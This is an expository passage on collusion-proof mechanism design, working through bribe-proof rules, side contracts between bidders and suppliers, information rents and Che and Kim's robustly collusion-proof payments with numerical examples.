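Schummer's argument relies on agents being nearly indifferent, so a designer may avoid the problem if the possible types are far apart. Mihalák and colleagues show that this works when every agent's cost is either low or high and the designer either hires each agent or doesn't. The designer picks the cheapest combination, breaks ties in a fixed order and pays each hired agent the average of the two possible costs.

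The payment of 3 in the earlier two-route example, where costs are 2 or 4, follows this rule. An owner who gets the job gains 1 if her cost is low and loses 1 if it is high. A lie that changes the route therefore costs the liar 1, and no other owner can gain more than 1 from it. The rule resists any bribe from one owner to another and also two owners lying together.

The rule fails when there is a third possible cost. Suppose costs can be 2, 3 or 4, and two routes each have two owners, with costs of 2 and 3. The buyer chooses between the routes by its tie-breaking order. The owner with a cost of 3 on the chosen route makes no profit, so she loses nothing by claiming 4. The job then moves to the other route, where the owner with a cost of 2 gains 1, so any bribe of less than 1 leaves both owners better off. Changing the payment doesn't help, because Mihalák and colleagues prove that an average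 payment of 3 is the only one that works when costs are 2 or 4. Therefore, with three possible costs, no bribe-proof rule can always find the cheapest route on every network.

Larger coalitions are a problem even with two costs, because the two owners on the unused route can pool their gains to bribe one on the chosen route. Mihalák and colleagues prove that no rule for finding the cheapest route can prevent such joint bribes on every network. Unlike with posted prices, then, a rule that resists bribery between pairs does not necessarily resist it in larger groups.

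Hiring one supplier from several is easier. With three possible costs, the buyer can pay a price equal to the middle cost. A hired supplier with that cost is still indifferent to being hired, but nobody has a reason to bribe her because every rival's cost is at least as high. This approach fails with four possible costs and two suppliers.

### Sharing out a fixed amount

Wakayama (2006), in *A Maximal Domain for the Existence of Bribe-proof Rules*, found a useful bribe-proof rule for dividing a fixed amount of something among people who each have an ideal share and are worse off the further their share moves from it in either direction. These people can bribe one another only with part of what they receive.

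Suppose three workers must divide 12 hours of work and want 2, 6 and 10 hours. The *uniform rule* gives everyone their ideal amount up to a common limit, here 5 hours, so they get 2, 5 and 5. The third worker wants more, so might ask the first to claim that she wants only 1 hour. The shares would then be 1, 5.5 and 5.5. The third worker would gain half an hour but would have to give the first an hour to restore her ideal share. The bribe fails because the second worker gets half of the time that the lie frees up.

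Wakayama proved that the uniform rule is the only bribe-proof rule in this setting that treats people with the same preferences equally well. The result depends on the absence of money, a limit that an outside briber who pays in cash would not face.

*Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (2025) replaces dominant-strategy honesty with a guarantee that each honest player receives a minimum expected payoff, even if everyone else colludes against her. This does not ensure that every report is true. For one problem of repeatedly allocating a single good, the mechanism achieves at least 87.2% of the highest possible total utility.

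### Bidders who don't know each other's values

The bidders with values of 10 and 9 could agree on a bribe because they knew each other's values. In *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price Auctions*, Eső and Schummer (2002) asked whether uncertainty about those values would protect the seller. In their model, each of two bidders knows only their own value, and one can offer the other a bribe to stay out of the auction.

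Suppose each bidder's value for the item is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £90. In the equilibrium that Eső and Schummer find most plausible, the briber offers half his value if it is below £60, and £30 otherwise. A briber who values the item at £40 therefore offers £20, which reveals his value. A rival who values it at £50 would gain only £10 by competing, so she accepts the bribe, and the item goes to the bidder who values it less. A rival who values it at £70 would gain £30 by competing, so she refuses.

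With these strategies, the bribe succeeds two times in three, and the lower-value bidder wins one time in six. The seller's average revenue falls from £30 to about £6.70. Uncertainty therefore prevents some bribes, but far too few to protect the seller.

There is also an equilibrium without bribes, but it requires the rival to believe that an unexpected offer comes from a bidder with a value near zero, even though such a bidder would lose money if the rival accepted the bribe. Eső and Schummer reject this belief as unreasonable. The published version, *Bribing and Signaling in the Second-Price Auction* (2004), concludes that every robust equilibrium involves bribery.

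A more flexible offer removes even the remaining protection. In *Perfect bidder collusion through bribe and request* (Lu, Lu and Riis, 2019), the briber can offer the rival a choice between taking a bribe to stay out and paying him to stay out. In equilibrium, the briber asks for a payment equal to his own value, which is what the rival would have paid the seller if she had won. She never does better by refusing, so the bidders always collude and the winner pays the seller nothing.

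Other rules do better against uncertain colluders. Schummer discusses a 1996 result by Jacques Crémer on Groves mechanisms with two possible outcomes. Some of these mechanisms resist every side contract between two agents that makes honesty a dominant strategy for both. Groups of three can still manipulate all such mechanisms, although two of the three can then cheat the third. Pairs have difficulty because a bribe for lying also attracts agents who would have made the same report honestly. For example, if the bidder who values the item at 10 pays anyone who claims to value it at 9 to bid 1, a bidder who values it at 1 can claim to value it at 9 and collect the bribe.

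## How does private information make side deals costly?

The bidder in the last example couldn't aim a bribe at one type of rival. Anyone who pays an agent to lie or stay silent has the same difficulty if they don't know what doing so costs the agent. Myerson's method can be used to calculate how much this adds to the bribe.

### The price of silence when only the seller knows it

Suppose the hotel developer gains 1 if an auditor hides her evidence, and she gives up a reward of *c* by hiding it. She knows *c*, but the developer knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If he knew *c*, he could always buy her silence at a profit. Without knowing *c*, he expects her to accept an offer of *p* with probability *p*, which gives him an expected profit of *p*(1 − *p*). His best offer is ½, and she refuses it half the time.

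*Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson 1981) gives the mirror image of this example. A seller faces one buyer whose value for an object is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the object is worthless to the seller, he should demand 50, even though he will then fail to sell it half the time.

The developer might hope to do better with a menu of offers, a lottery or a long negotiation. By the revelation principle, any such scheme is equivalent to one in which the auditor states her cost truthfully, and the scheme then fixes a payment and a probability *q*(*c*) that she stays silent. Let *U*(*c*) be her expected gain from the deal. If she has cost *c* but claims a higher cost *c*′, she gets what an auditor with cost *c*′ would get, plus a saving of *c*′ − *c* whenever she stays silent. Honesty therefore requires

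U(c) ≥ U(c′) + (c′ − c) q(c′).

An auditor with cost *c*′ must likewise have no reason to claim *c*. As the two costs approach each other, these two conditions together force *U* to fall at the rate *q*(*c*). Adding up from the highest cost gives the *envelope formula*:

U(c) = U(1) + ∫ q(t) dt, with t running from c to 1.

If the auditor with the highest cost gains nothing, *U*(*c*) is the information rent of an auditor with cost *c*. At a price of ½, for example, an auditor with a cost of 0.2 earns a rent of 0.3. Because the formula depends only on which types stay silent and on what the highest-cost type receives, the developer can't reduce these rents by changing how he negotiates.

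Let *F*(*c*) be the probability that the cost is at most *c*, and *f*(*c*) its density. Averaging the envelope formula over all types shows that the developer expects to pay

E[q(c) × (c + F(c)/f(c))] + U(1).

The expression *c* + *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*) is the auditor's *virtual cost*. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then *F*(*c*) = *c* and *f*(*c*) = 1, so the virtual cost is 2*c*. The developer should buy silence only from auditors for whom 2*c* is at most 1. He can do this by offering ½.

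The doubling comes from auditors who would have accepted less. Suppose the developer faces 100 auditors and raises his offer from 0.50 to 0.51. He wins over about one more auditor and pays her about 0.5. He also pays an extra 0.01 to each of the 50 who would have accepted anyway, which adds another 0.5. The additional auditor therefore costs him about 1, twice her true cost.

### A deal that needs two agents

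Now suppose the developer needs two auditors to stay silent. Their costs are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If he knew both costs, he could close the deal whenever they added up to at most 1, which happens half the time.

If he doesn't know them, his expected profit is

E[(1 − 2c₁ − 2c₂) × x(c₁, c₂)] − U₁(1) − U₂(1),

where *x* is the probability that the deal closes. He does best by closing it only when 2*c*₁ + 2*c*₂ is at most 1, so the true costs can add up to at most ½. This has probability 1/8. He can pay each auditor ½ minus the other's cost, the highest cost she could have claimed without losing the deal. If the costs are 0.1 and 0.2, he pays 0.4 to the second auditor and 0.3 to the first, and keeps 0.3. If they are 0.3 and 0.4, he walks away from a deal that would have left 0.3 to share.

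An organiser who wants no profit can close more deals, but he still has to cover the rents. Suppose he closes the deal whenever the costs add up to at most *k*. For totals up to 1, the density of a total *s* is *s* itself, so his average surplus is

∫ (1 − 2s) s ds, with s running from 0 to k, = k²/2 − 2k³/3.

This reaches zero at *k* = ¾. At *k* = 1, where he would close every worthwhile deal, he loses 1/6 on average and would need a subsidy.

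| Who arranges the deal | Highest total cost at which it closes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A briber who knows both costs | 1 | 1/2 |
| An organiser who must break even | 3/4 | 9/32 |
| A briber who maximises profit | 1/2 | 1/8 |

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, derived these limits for a buyer and a seller whose values for an object are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1. To maximise their total gain, the two should trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ¼. A profit-seeking broker requires a gap of ½. The two-auditor deal is the same problem, with 1 minus the second auditor's cost as the buyer's value.

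A simple bargaining game studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson achieves the break-even result. In the auditors' version, each names the sum she wants. If the two sums total at most 1, the deal goes through and they split anything left over equally. In equilibrium, an auditor with cost *c* asks for ¼ + 2*c*/3. With costs of 0.3 and 0.5, they ask for 0.45 and about 0.58, which total more than 1, so the deal fails even though it would have left them 0.2 to share after costs. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other rules produce a higher total gain if the traders can refuse to take part.

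The designer pays the same rewards whether or not the briber knows them, so the briber's ignorance adds protection without raising the designer's payments. This protection is limited, because an organiser could pay each auditor 1 and always succeed if the deal were worth 2. The types must also be spread over a range. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. At a fixed price of 2, the two trade whenever a deal is worthwhile.

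### A designer who anticipates the side contract

So far the official rewards have been fixed, but Laffont and Martimort asked in 1997 what contract the designer should offer if it expects the agents to respond with a side contract. They studied two suppliers of inputs that the designer needs in equal amounts. As in Che and Kim's model, the suppliers accept the official contract before they can collude.

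The organiser in this model maximises the suppliers' combined profit. The suppliers must want to tell him the truth, and each must do at least as well as she would by playing the official contract on her own. If one supplier refuses the side deal, the other's beliefs about her don't change.

Laffont (1997), in *Collusion et information asymétrique*, explains the model's simplifying assumptions. The organiser is uninformed, so its offer can't reveal private information. There are only two suppliers, so they can't split into smaller coalitions, and each has one of two possible costs, which keeps the number of constraints manageable. Side contracts are also enforceable at no cost, so private information is the only obstacle to collusion.

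According to the *collusion-proofness principle*, the designer never needs to offer a contract that invites collusion. Suppose the designer offers a contract *G*, and the organiser's best response is a side contract *S*. The designer can replace *G* with a new contract under which the suppliers report their true costs and get the same outcome as under *G* and *S* together. For example, suppose *S* made a pair with one low and one high cost claim two high costs, and moved £1 from one supplier to the other. When the pair report their true costs, the new contract treats them as *G* would treat two high-cost suppliers and moves the same £1 between them.

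If the organiser could still gain from some side contract *S*′ under the new contract, he could have combined *S* and *S*′ in response to *G* and done better than with *S* alone. But *S* was his best response, so no such *S*′ exists. The designer can therefore limit its search to contracts under which the organiser cannot gain from a side contract.

The principle guarantees only that an equilibrium without collusion exists, and there may be others. The designer might also ask the suppliers which side contract they have signed, but the organiser could tell them how to answer that too. In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (1998, final version 2000), Laffont and Martimort end this regress with an assumption that favours the colluders.

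### What the pair must not gain

Let *T* be the total official payment and *Q* the output the designer orders, both of which depend on the two reports. If the organiser knew the suppliers' unit costs θ₁ and θ₂, the contract would be collusion-proof if, for every pair of costs and every pair of false reports *r*₁ and *r*₂,

T(θ₁, θ₂) − (θ₁ + θ₂) Q(θ₁, θ₂) ≥ T(r₁, r₂) − (θ₁ + θ₂) Q(r₁, r₂).

An organiser who has to learn the costs must also consider how each lie affects the rents he pays. He therefore uses virtual costs in place of true ones. Laffont and Martimort derived the formula for agents who value a public good. For suppliers, it says that a pair with one low cost θ_L and one high cost θ_H counts as having a combined cost of

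θ_L + θ_H + ε × (p_LL / p_LH) × (θ_H − θ_L).

Here p_LL is the probability that both costs are low, and p_LH is the probability that the first is low and the second high. The number ε ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the organiser has no trouble keeping low-cost suppliers honest, and it rises as this becomes harder. The designer can influence ε through the official contract.

Suppose each supplier's cost is independent and equally likely to be 2 or 4. A pair with one supplier of each type has a combined cost of 6, but the organiser may treat that cost as anything from 6 to almost 8.

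### Independent costs

Laffont and Martimort found in 1997 that if the suppliers' costs are independent, collusion need not cost the designer anything. For example, suppose that when output is *Q* units, one more unit is worth 48/*Q* to the designer. Without collusion, the designer's best contract orders 12 units if both costs are 2, 6 if they differ and 4 if both are 4. The designer arrives at these quantities by counting a high cost of 4 as 6, its virtual cost. If it used the true costs, it would order 8 units when the costs differ and 6 when both are 4.

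Quesada (2004), in *Collusion as an Informed Principal Problem*, gives a formula for payments that make honesty a dominant strategy under this contract. With these numbers, the payments are:

| True costs | Output | Official payments | Combined profit from honesty | Best combined profit from a joint lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 12 | 36 and 36 | 24 | 20 |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 20 and 24 | 8 | 8 |
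| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 | 0 | −4 |

In this case, no pair of suppliers gains by lying, even if they know each other's costs. The designer obstructs the side deal through its choice of payments rather than by relying on private information. Many sets of payments give each type of supplier the same average payment, and the designer can pick one that also keeps pairs honest.

The designer loses this freedom if it must pay both suppliers the same amount whatever they report. Laffont and Martimort also studied such "anonymous" contracts, and Laffont says this restriction creates the suppliers' potential gain from colluding. One justification for the restriction is that the suppliers might agree to share all official payments equally.

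### Checking one report against another

Checking correlated reports against each other is powerful when agents don't collude. In another example from Myerson's 1981 paper, two bidders each value an object at 10 or 100, and their values match two times in three. The seller wants to charge the winner his full value. A bidder with a value of 100 might claim 10. One time in three his rival's value is 10, and he then has an even chance of getting the object for 90 less than his value, so the lie gains him 15 on average.

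The seller can cancel this gain by attaching a bet to every claim of 10. The bidder pays 30 if the rival claims 100 and receives 15 if the rival claims 10. A bidder whose value is 10 breaks even on average, because his rival's value is also 10 two times in three. A bidder who claims 10 when his value is 100 loses 15 on average. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and the seller earns 70, the entire value of the object to the bidders.

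Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean proved in the 1980s that a designer can almost always do this, however weak the correlation. But the bets have to grow as the correlation weakens. If the bidders' values matched 51% of the time, the bidder would have to pay about 562 or receive about 540. If they matched 50.1% of the time, both sums would be about 5,600. At exactly 50%, the designer can't use bets to tell the two types apart. The seller's best option is then to sell only at 100, which earns 75 on average, compared with nearly 77.5 if there were even the slightest correlation.

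Meng and Tian (2014), in *Collusion-Proof Mechanism Design in Two-Agent Nonlinear Pricing Environments*, describe this sudden jump and weakness against collusion as drawbacks of Crémer and McLean's method. Laffont adds that, paradoxically, the designer can exploit agents most fully when they know one another best, which is also when they should find it easiest to collude.

The bets fail if the bidders coordinate their lies. Suppose both value the object at 100. Neither gains anything if they are honest, but if both claim 10, each collects 15 from the bet and one of them buys the object for 10, for a combined gain of 120. If their values match 51% of the time, the same lie earns them about 1,170. The weaker the correlation between their values, the more the seller's bets pay them to collude.

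The bidders may not even need a side contract. Myerson notes that the auction has a second equilibrium in which both bidders always claim 10, although other versions of the auction avoid this. He also calculates that a seller who can never pay the bidders earns at most 66⅔, by selling only at 100. Under this rule, the bidders gain nothing by lying together, and the seller's revenue approaches 75 smoothly as the correlation disappears.

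### How collusion removes the jump

In their paper on correlation, Laffont and Martimort found the same smoothness in the designer's best collusion-proof contract. They considered a government that funds a public good for two residents, each with a high or low value for it. Suppose the good is a park, and each unit of its size is worth 4 to a high-value resident and 2 to a low-value one. A park of size *x* costs *x*²/2, and each pound of public money costs society two pounds because taxes distort the economy. High and low values are equally likely.

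If both values are high, the government always builds a park of size 8. Laffont and Martimort's formulas give these sizes in the other cases:

| Chance that the values match | Values differ, no collusion | Values differ, collusion possible | Both low, no collusion | Both low, collusion possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 51% | 6 | 4.97 | 4 | 2.06 |
| 60% | 6 | 4.65 | 4 | 2.47 |
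| 98% | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3.96 |

Without collusion, a move from 50% to 51% is enough for the government to build parks of the ideal sizes, 6 and 4. If the residents can collude, the same move barely changes the sizes. The government can't use extreme rewards and penalties, because these would give the residents a reason to lie together. It must instead leave high-value residents some rent, and it builds smaller parks to keep that rent down.

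When the correlation is weak, the best contract has ε = 0, meaning that it satisfies the same coalition constraints as if the residents knew each other's values. The residents' ignorance of each other's values therefore does not help the government prevent them from lying.

When the residents' values match 98% of the time, their ignorance of each other's values helps the government a great deal. The government builds nothing if the reports differ, and society loses little from this because honest reports differ only 2% of the time. A mixed pair would like to lie to get a park. But if the organiser arranged this, high-value residents would be more tempted to tell him that their values were low, and both values are high 49 times as often as the first is high and the second low. A mixed pair's combined value of 6 per unit can therefore count for as little as −92 in his calculation. If the residents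 knew each other's values, he would not face this obstacle, and the government would have to build the same park of about 2.1 units for a mixed pair as for two low-value residents.

Jeon (2005), in *Failure to Collude in the Presence of Asymmetric Information*, found a similar obstacle for suppliers with limited liability. A cap on losses rules out Crémer and McLean's large bets, so the designer must leave the suppliers some rent even without collusion. If their costs are strongly correlated, the best contract orders less from a mixed pair, with one low-cost and one high-cost supplier, than from two high-cost suppliers. A mixed pair would therefore gain if both claimed high costs. But if the organiser arranged this lie, low-cost suppliers would be more tempted to deceive him, because claiming a high cost would bring more work. Jeon shows that the extra rent needed to keep them honest with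 him exceeds the gain from the lie. The designer then loses nothing to collusion, provided that two low costs are more likely than a given mixed pair.

Whether the seller's best result changes smoothly with correlation depends on what the agents can trade. Meng and Tian studied two buyers who can coordinate their lies and resell goods to each other. If the buyers' types are positively correlated, the seller's best result stays strictly below the result for independent types, even as the correlation approaches zero. The result therefore jumps at zero correlation again, but in the opposite direction. Che and Kim found that many designers with three or more agents can avoid such losses.

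### When one of the agents makes the offer

One of the colluding agents often proposes the deal and wants most of the gain. Quesada therefore modeled one supplier making the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The designer still loses nothing from collusion if the suppliers' costs are independent and both suppliers have already accepted the official contract.

The result changes if the suppliers collude before accepting the official contract and the supplier making the offer can threaten to punish a refusal. Suppose Ann and Bob face the payments in the earlier table, and Ann commits to reporting a high cost if Bob rejects her offer. She could make the threat credible by leaving a deposit that she loses if she doesn't carry it out. If Bob's cost is low, he would normally expect to earn 10, but after a refusal he would earn only 8.

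Ann can therefore demand that Bob pay her 4 whenever both costs are low. Bob might try to avoid the fee by telling her that his cost is high. To prevent this, the side contract has them both report high costs whenever Ann's cost is low and Bob claims a high one. If Bob lied, he would get a smaller order and earn 8, the same as he earns after paying the fee. When Ann's cost is low and Bob's really is high, she earns 8 whether they report truthfully or both report high costs, so she loses nothing from the false report and gains the full fee when both costs are low.

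The official payments fail because Ann acts on virtual costs rather than true ones. At the true combined cost of 6, a mixed pair would be indifferent between honesty and claiming two high costs. Ann treats the cost as 8, because extra output for a high-cost Bob makes it harder to collect the fee from a low-cost Bob. At 8, she prefers the lie, which is worth 0, to honesty, which is worth −4.

The designer could fix this if the suppliers had to accept the official contract before colluding. It could adjust Ann's payments when her cost is high so that she gains 2 if Bob's cost is low and loses 2 if it is high. But if they collude first, Ann learns Bob's cost in time to refuse the contract when she would lose 2. Quesada shows that the designer must then give Ann extra rent and change what it orders. In this example, it orders 6 units if only Bob's cost is low, but 4.8 if only Ann's is low or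 if both are high.

With the same timing and threats, a neutral organiser would have cost the designer nothing. Such an organiser cares only about the agents' combined profit, so he has no reason to distort output to move money from Bob to Ann. Quesada compares the problem created by a self-interested organiser to that of two monopolists in one supply chain, each adding a markup. Private information can therefore hurt the designer as well as the colluders, and a contract that defeats a neutral organiser may fail against a self-interested one. Quesada suggests letting the organiser give more weight to the agent with more bargaining power.

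## When does collusion cost the designer nothing?

Quesada's payments protected the designer at no cost, but only for two suppliers with two possible costs each. Che and Kim's construction works far more widely. The designer fixes its own payoff in advance and leaves the agents to share the rest, so they can't reduce the designer's payoff by lying together.

### A fixed price for two suppliers

In Che and Kim's example, a buyer values a job at more than 2, and either of two suppliers can do it. Each supplier knows its own cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In a second-price auction, the lower bidder gets the job at a price equal to the higher bid. If both bid their true costs, the buyer pays the higher cost, which is 2/3 on average. No other rule is cheaper for the buyer when suppliers act separately.

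If the suppliers collude, one bids 1 and the other gets the job at that price. They can first hold a private auction to decide who gets it. Each offers the other (1 − *c*)/3 for the right to bid unopposed, where *c* is its own cost, and the higher offer wins. The cheaper supplier still does the job, but the buyer now pays 1.

In Che and Kim's mechanism, the buyer instead pays 2/3 to the losing bidder, who must then pay the winner's bid to the winner for doing the job. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost *c* bids 1/2 + *c*/3. If the costs are 0.3 and 0.6, the bids are 0.6 and 0.7. The supplier with the higher cost loses, receives 2/3, pays the winner 0.6 and keeps about 0.07. The winner makes a profit of 0.3.

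To check the equilibrium, suppose a supplier with cost *c* bids as if its cost were *t*. With probability 1 − *t*, its rival has a higher cost than *t*, so the supplier wins and gains 1/2 + *t*/3 − *c*. If the rival has a lower cost *x*, the supplier loses the auction and keeps 2/3 − (1/2 + *x*/3), which is 1/6 − *x*/3. Its expected profit is

(1 − t)(1/2 + t/3 − c) + ∫ (1/6 − x/3) dx, with x running from 0 to t, = 1/2 − c + ct − t²/2.

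The supplier's expected payoff is highest when *t* = *c*, where it equals (1 − *c*)²/2. This is the same as in an honest second-price auction, so the supplier is just as willing to take part.

Whatever the suppliers bid, the buyer pays 2/3 and one of them does the job. Their combined profit is 2/3 minus that supplier's cost. The cheaper supplier already does the job, so the pair cannot gain by lying.

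### Why the agents can't afford another outcome

The buyer and the suppliers in that example all benefit when the cheaper supplier does the job. Often, though, the agents as a group prefer a different outcome from the one the designer wants. *Auction design in the presence of collusion* (Pavlov, 2008) gives an example with one seller and two bidders. In a version with round numbers, each bidder's value for the item is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £360, and the item is worthless to the seller. Without collusion, the seller does best by selling to the bidder with the higher value, but only if that value is at least £180. The seller then earns £150 on average.

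The seller can guarantee itself £150 by charging each bidder £75 to take part. The bidders then choose whether to bid. Anyone who bids pays his bid to the other bidder, and the highest bidder gets the item. In equilibrium, bidders with values below £180 stay out, and the lowest bid is £90. A bidder with a value of £180 wins half the time with that bid, so he just breaks even on it.

Once they have paid the fees, the bidders would jointly like to take the item every time, because any further payments go to each other. But an organiser who doesn't know their values can't arrange this:

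| Lowest value at which a bidder gets the item | Average value created | Left after paying the seller £150 | Information rents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| £180 | £210 | £60 | £60 |
| £90 | £236.25 | £86.25 | £101.25 |
| £0 | £240 | £90 | £120 |

Lowering the cutoff from £180 to £0 creates £30 of extra value. It also gives low-value bidders a chance of winning, so high-value bidders have more to gain by pretending to have low values. To keep them honest, the organiser has to give up £60 in extra rents, and so ends up £30 worse off.

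Let *S* be the total value that an outcome creates for the designer and the agents, and let *R* be the least rent that makes the agents willing to take part and tell the truth. Without collusion, the designer can keep *S* − *R* and chooses the outcome that maximizes this amount. Call the maximum *V*. If a coalition must first pay the designer *V*, it has *S* − *V* left to cover *R*, so it can afford only outcomes for which *S* − *R* ≥ *V*. Since *V* is the maximum, those outcomes would have been equally good for the designer.

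Che and Kim call a contract *robustly collusion-proof* if every feasible side contract leaves the designer's expected payoff unchanged. The agents may still collude, but the designer doesn't need to know who organises the deal, whose interests it serves or whether the agents can trade goods afterwards.

### Building the payments

Suppose the designer already has a contract that works without collusion. It chooses a decision *q*(θ), worth *v*(*q*(θ)) to the designer, and pays agent *i* the amount *t*ᵢ(θ). Che and Kim keep the decisions and change the payments. In the version that treats all *n* agents alike, the new payment to agent *i* is

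v(q(θ))/n + gᵢ(θᵢ) − (the average of gⱼ(θⱼ) over the other agents) − ρᵢ,

where gᵢ(θᵢ) = E[tᵢ(θ) − v(q(θ))/n | θᵢ].

From agent *i*'s point of view, the first term cancels part of gᵢ on average, and the constant ρᵢ cancels the other agents' terms. She therefore expects the same payment as before for every report she might make, so honesty is still her best choice.

When we add up the payments to all the agents, the *g* terms cancel. The designer keeps a fixed sum, whatever the agents report, and pays out the rest of the decision's value.

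The construction works for any number of agents and for types that are discrete, continuous or made up of several characteristics. The types must be independent, since otherwise an agent could infer something about the other agents' terms from her own type. The agents must also be risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average payoff. The designer's payoff can depend only on the decision and the payments, because the designer must know how much it values a decision in order to charge for it.

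Quesada's result for a supplier who makes the side offer itself also generalises. Che and Kim prove it for two agents with finitely many independent types, provided that the agents have already accepted the original contract, that refusing the side offer doesn't change anyone's beliefs, and that honesty in the original contract is best for each agent whatever the other's type.

The procurement buyer could get the same result by paying a consortium 2/3 and letting a neutral manager choose the supplier. Hiring one supplier and letting it subcontract to the other is less reliable, because the first supplier may distort the work to increase its own profit. Che and Kim use earlier results to show that subcontracting matches direct contracting in general only if the buyer can monitor each supplier's output and the first supplier must accept the contract before talking to the second.

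### Correlated types

When types are correlated, the new payments must give each agent the same expected payment as before for every combination of true type and report. They must also add up to the designer's value minus a constant for every set of reports.

With two agents who have two types each, the designer can choose 8 payments but must satisfy 12 equations, so the construction almost always fails. Adding a third agent with three types raises the number of payments to 36 but the number of equations to only 29. Che and Kim use a result by Kosenok and Severinov to show that a solution then almost always exists, as it does with four or more agents. Three agents with two types each are an exception. There are 24 payments and only 20 equations in that case, but some of the equations almost always conflict.

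In the last section, the government lost its gain from even slight correlation when two residents could collude. With enough agents, the designer recovers that gain. Even if they all collude, it can make the best decision and leave them no rent, as in Crémer and McLean's method. The bets must still be very large when the correlation is weak, so the agents must be able to pay if they lose.

### When only some agents collude

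Colluding agents can also exploit agents outside their group. Suppose a third supplier, Carol, competes with Ann and Bob, who collude. If Carol expects them to manipulate her price, she may change her bid or not bid at all.

Che and Kim solve this problem for independent types by treating Carol separately. Her payments must make it worthwhile for her to participate and be honest, whatever the others report. Ann and Bob then bear the buyer's remaining risk.

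With three suppliers whose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the buyer pays a fixed total of 1/2, which is the average price in an honest second-price auction. If Carol bids lowest, she does the job for the next-lowest bid, and Ann and Bob share what is left. Suppose Carol's cost is 0.2, Ann's is 0.4 and Bob's is 0.7. Carol receives 0.4, leaving 0.1 for the other two. If Ann and Bob both claimed a cost of 1, Carol would receive 1 and they would have to pay the other 0.5 themselves. They might prefer to underbid and push Carol's price down, but the rents needed to arrange this would exceed their budget.

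The designer needs to identify only two agents who would belong to any coalition, without knowing who else has joined. Many standard auctions and procurement problems meet the conditions on Carol's payments. Che and Kim leave open what happens when only some agents collude and their types are correlated.

### Who can bear the risk

The agents bear all the risk because the designer's payoff is fixed. In the two-supplier example, suppose both costs are close to 1, so both suppliers bid about 5/6. The winner receives about 5/6 for a job that costs it about 1, while the loser receives 2/3 and pays out about 5/6. Each loses about 1/6. A supplier with such a high cost still breaks even on average, because it makes money when its rival's cost is low.

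A supplier that dislikes risk would demand extra pay for this gamble, and one with limited liability might be unable to cover the loss. Some bidders in the auction might not have £75 for the entry fee. Che and Kim conclude that preventing collusion has a cost in such cases. A designer who dislikes risk, however, has an extra reason to use the construction.

Unlike an honest bid in a second-price auction, a bid of 1/2 + *c*/3 is best only if the supplier believes that its rival's cost is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and that its rival uses the same formula. The buyer must also know this distribution, or it may offer the wrong price. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* relaxes one such requirement for repeated problems by having players report their initial types instead of assuming that the designer knows them.

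### When a cartel decides who takes part

In Che and Kim's model, the agents accept the contract before they collude. If they can share what they know first, the two suppliers may refuse the fixed price whenever both their costs exceed 2/3, which happens one time in nine. The two bidders can likewise refuse to pay the £150 in fees whenever both their values are below £150. If the bidders always did this, the seller's average revenue would fall to about £124.

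Pavlov's solution is to charge £200 only when the item sells. It sells three times in four, so the seller still earns £150 on average. If only one bidder bids, he gets the item and pays the seller £200. If both bid, the higher bidder gets the item and pays his bid to the other bidder, who pays the seller £200. In equilibrium, a bidder with a value *v* of at least £180 bids £130 + *v*/3. At a value of £180, he loses £20 if he bids alone and gains £20 on average if his rival outbids him. The two cases are equally likely, so he breaks even on average and is just willing to bid.

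The bidders would do better on average by buying only when the higher value exceeds £200, and the seller's revenue would then fall to about £138. But any bidder who values the item at more than about £190 would be up to about £5 worse off and would refuse the deal. High-value bidders earn their rents because bidders with lower values sometimes win, and this plan makes such wins rarer. The organiser can't compensate only the high-value bidders, because others would claim to have high values too.

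Pavlov gives an exact condition for avoiding any loss when all *n* bidders belong to one cartel and their values are independent draws from the same well-behaved distribution. Let *v\** be the lowest value at which the seller would sell without collusion, and let Π\* be its average revenue. With *F* as the distribution of values and *f* as its density, the condition is

v* + F(v*)/f(v*) ≥ Π*/(1 − F(v*)ⁿ).

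The right-hand side is the price per sale that would bring in Π\* on average. In the example, the left-hand side is £360 and the right-hand side is £200.

The condition fails if, without collusion, the seller would always sell, because the left-hand side is then the lowest possible value. For example, if two bidders' values are spread evenly from £10 to £11, the seller earns about £10.33 without collusion. Pavlov's best contract with one price for everyone earns £10.098 against a cartel. Charging the bidders different prices and offering them a lottery raises this to £10.105, if they can't resell the item to each other. The procurement buyer is in a similar position, since it always wants the job done.

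Che and Kim (2009), in *Optimal collusion-proof auctions*, add that the seller also loses nothing when at least one bidder doesn't collude or when the bidders form several separate cartels. In both cases, as in Pavlov's £200 sale, a cartel sometimes goes without the item even under the rule that is best for the seller when bidders are honest. According to a 2007 version of the paper, when collusion does cost the seller something, the best auction still sometimes denies the item to every colluding bidder.

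These results assume that if a bidder refuses the side deal, everyone plays the official auction as usual. *Efficient Collusion in Optimal Auctions* (Dequiedt, 2006) lets the cartel commit to punishing a bidder who refuses. In Pavlov's auction, a bidder with a value of £360 expects to gain £135 from ordinary play. If his rival has committed to bidding £280 against him, he can gain only £80, whether he outbids his rival or lets his rival win. He may therefore accept a deal that he would otherwise have refused.

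In Dequiedt's model, each of two bidders has either a high or a low value for the item, and the seller's best response to collusion is to let the cartel act as one efficient buyer. If the bidders can resell the item to each other and their values are equally likely to be £80 or £100, the seller earns £90 without collusion but only £80 against the cartel. If the values are £40 or £100 instead, the seller earns £75 either way, because selling only to high-value bidders is best even without collusion.

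To protect a bidder who refuses the side deal, the seller could offer good terms to anyone who turns up alone. But the cartel could then get those terms by keeping one of the two bidders at home. Dequiedt attributes the difference from Pavlov's result mainly to how refusals are treated. Pavlov is unsure whether the punishments play a part, or whether having only two possible values explains the whole difference.

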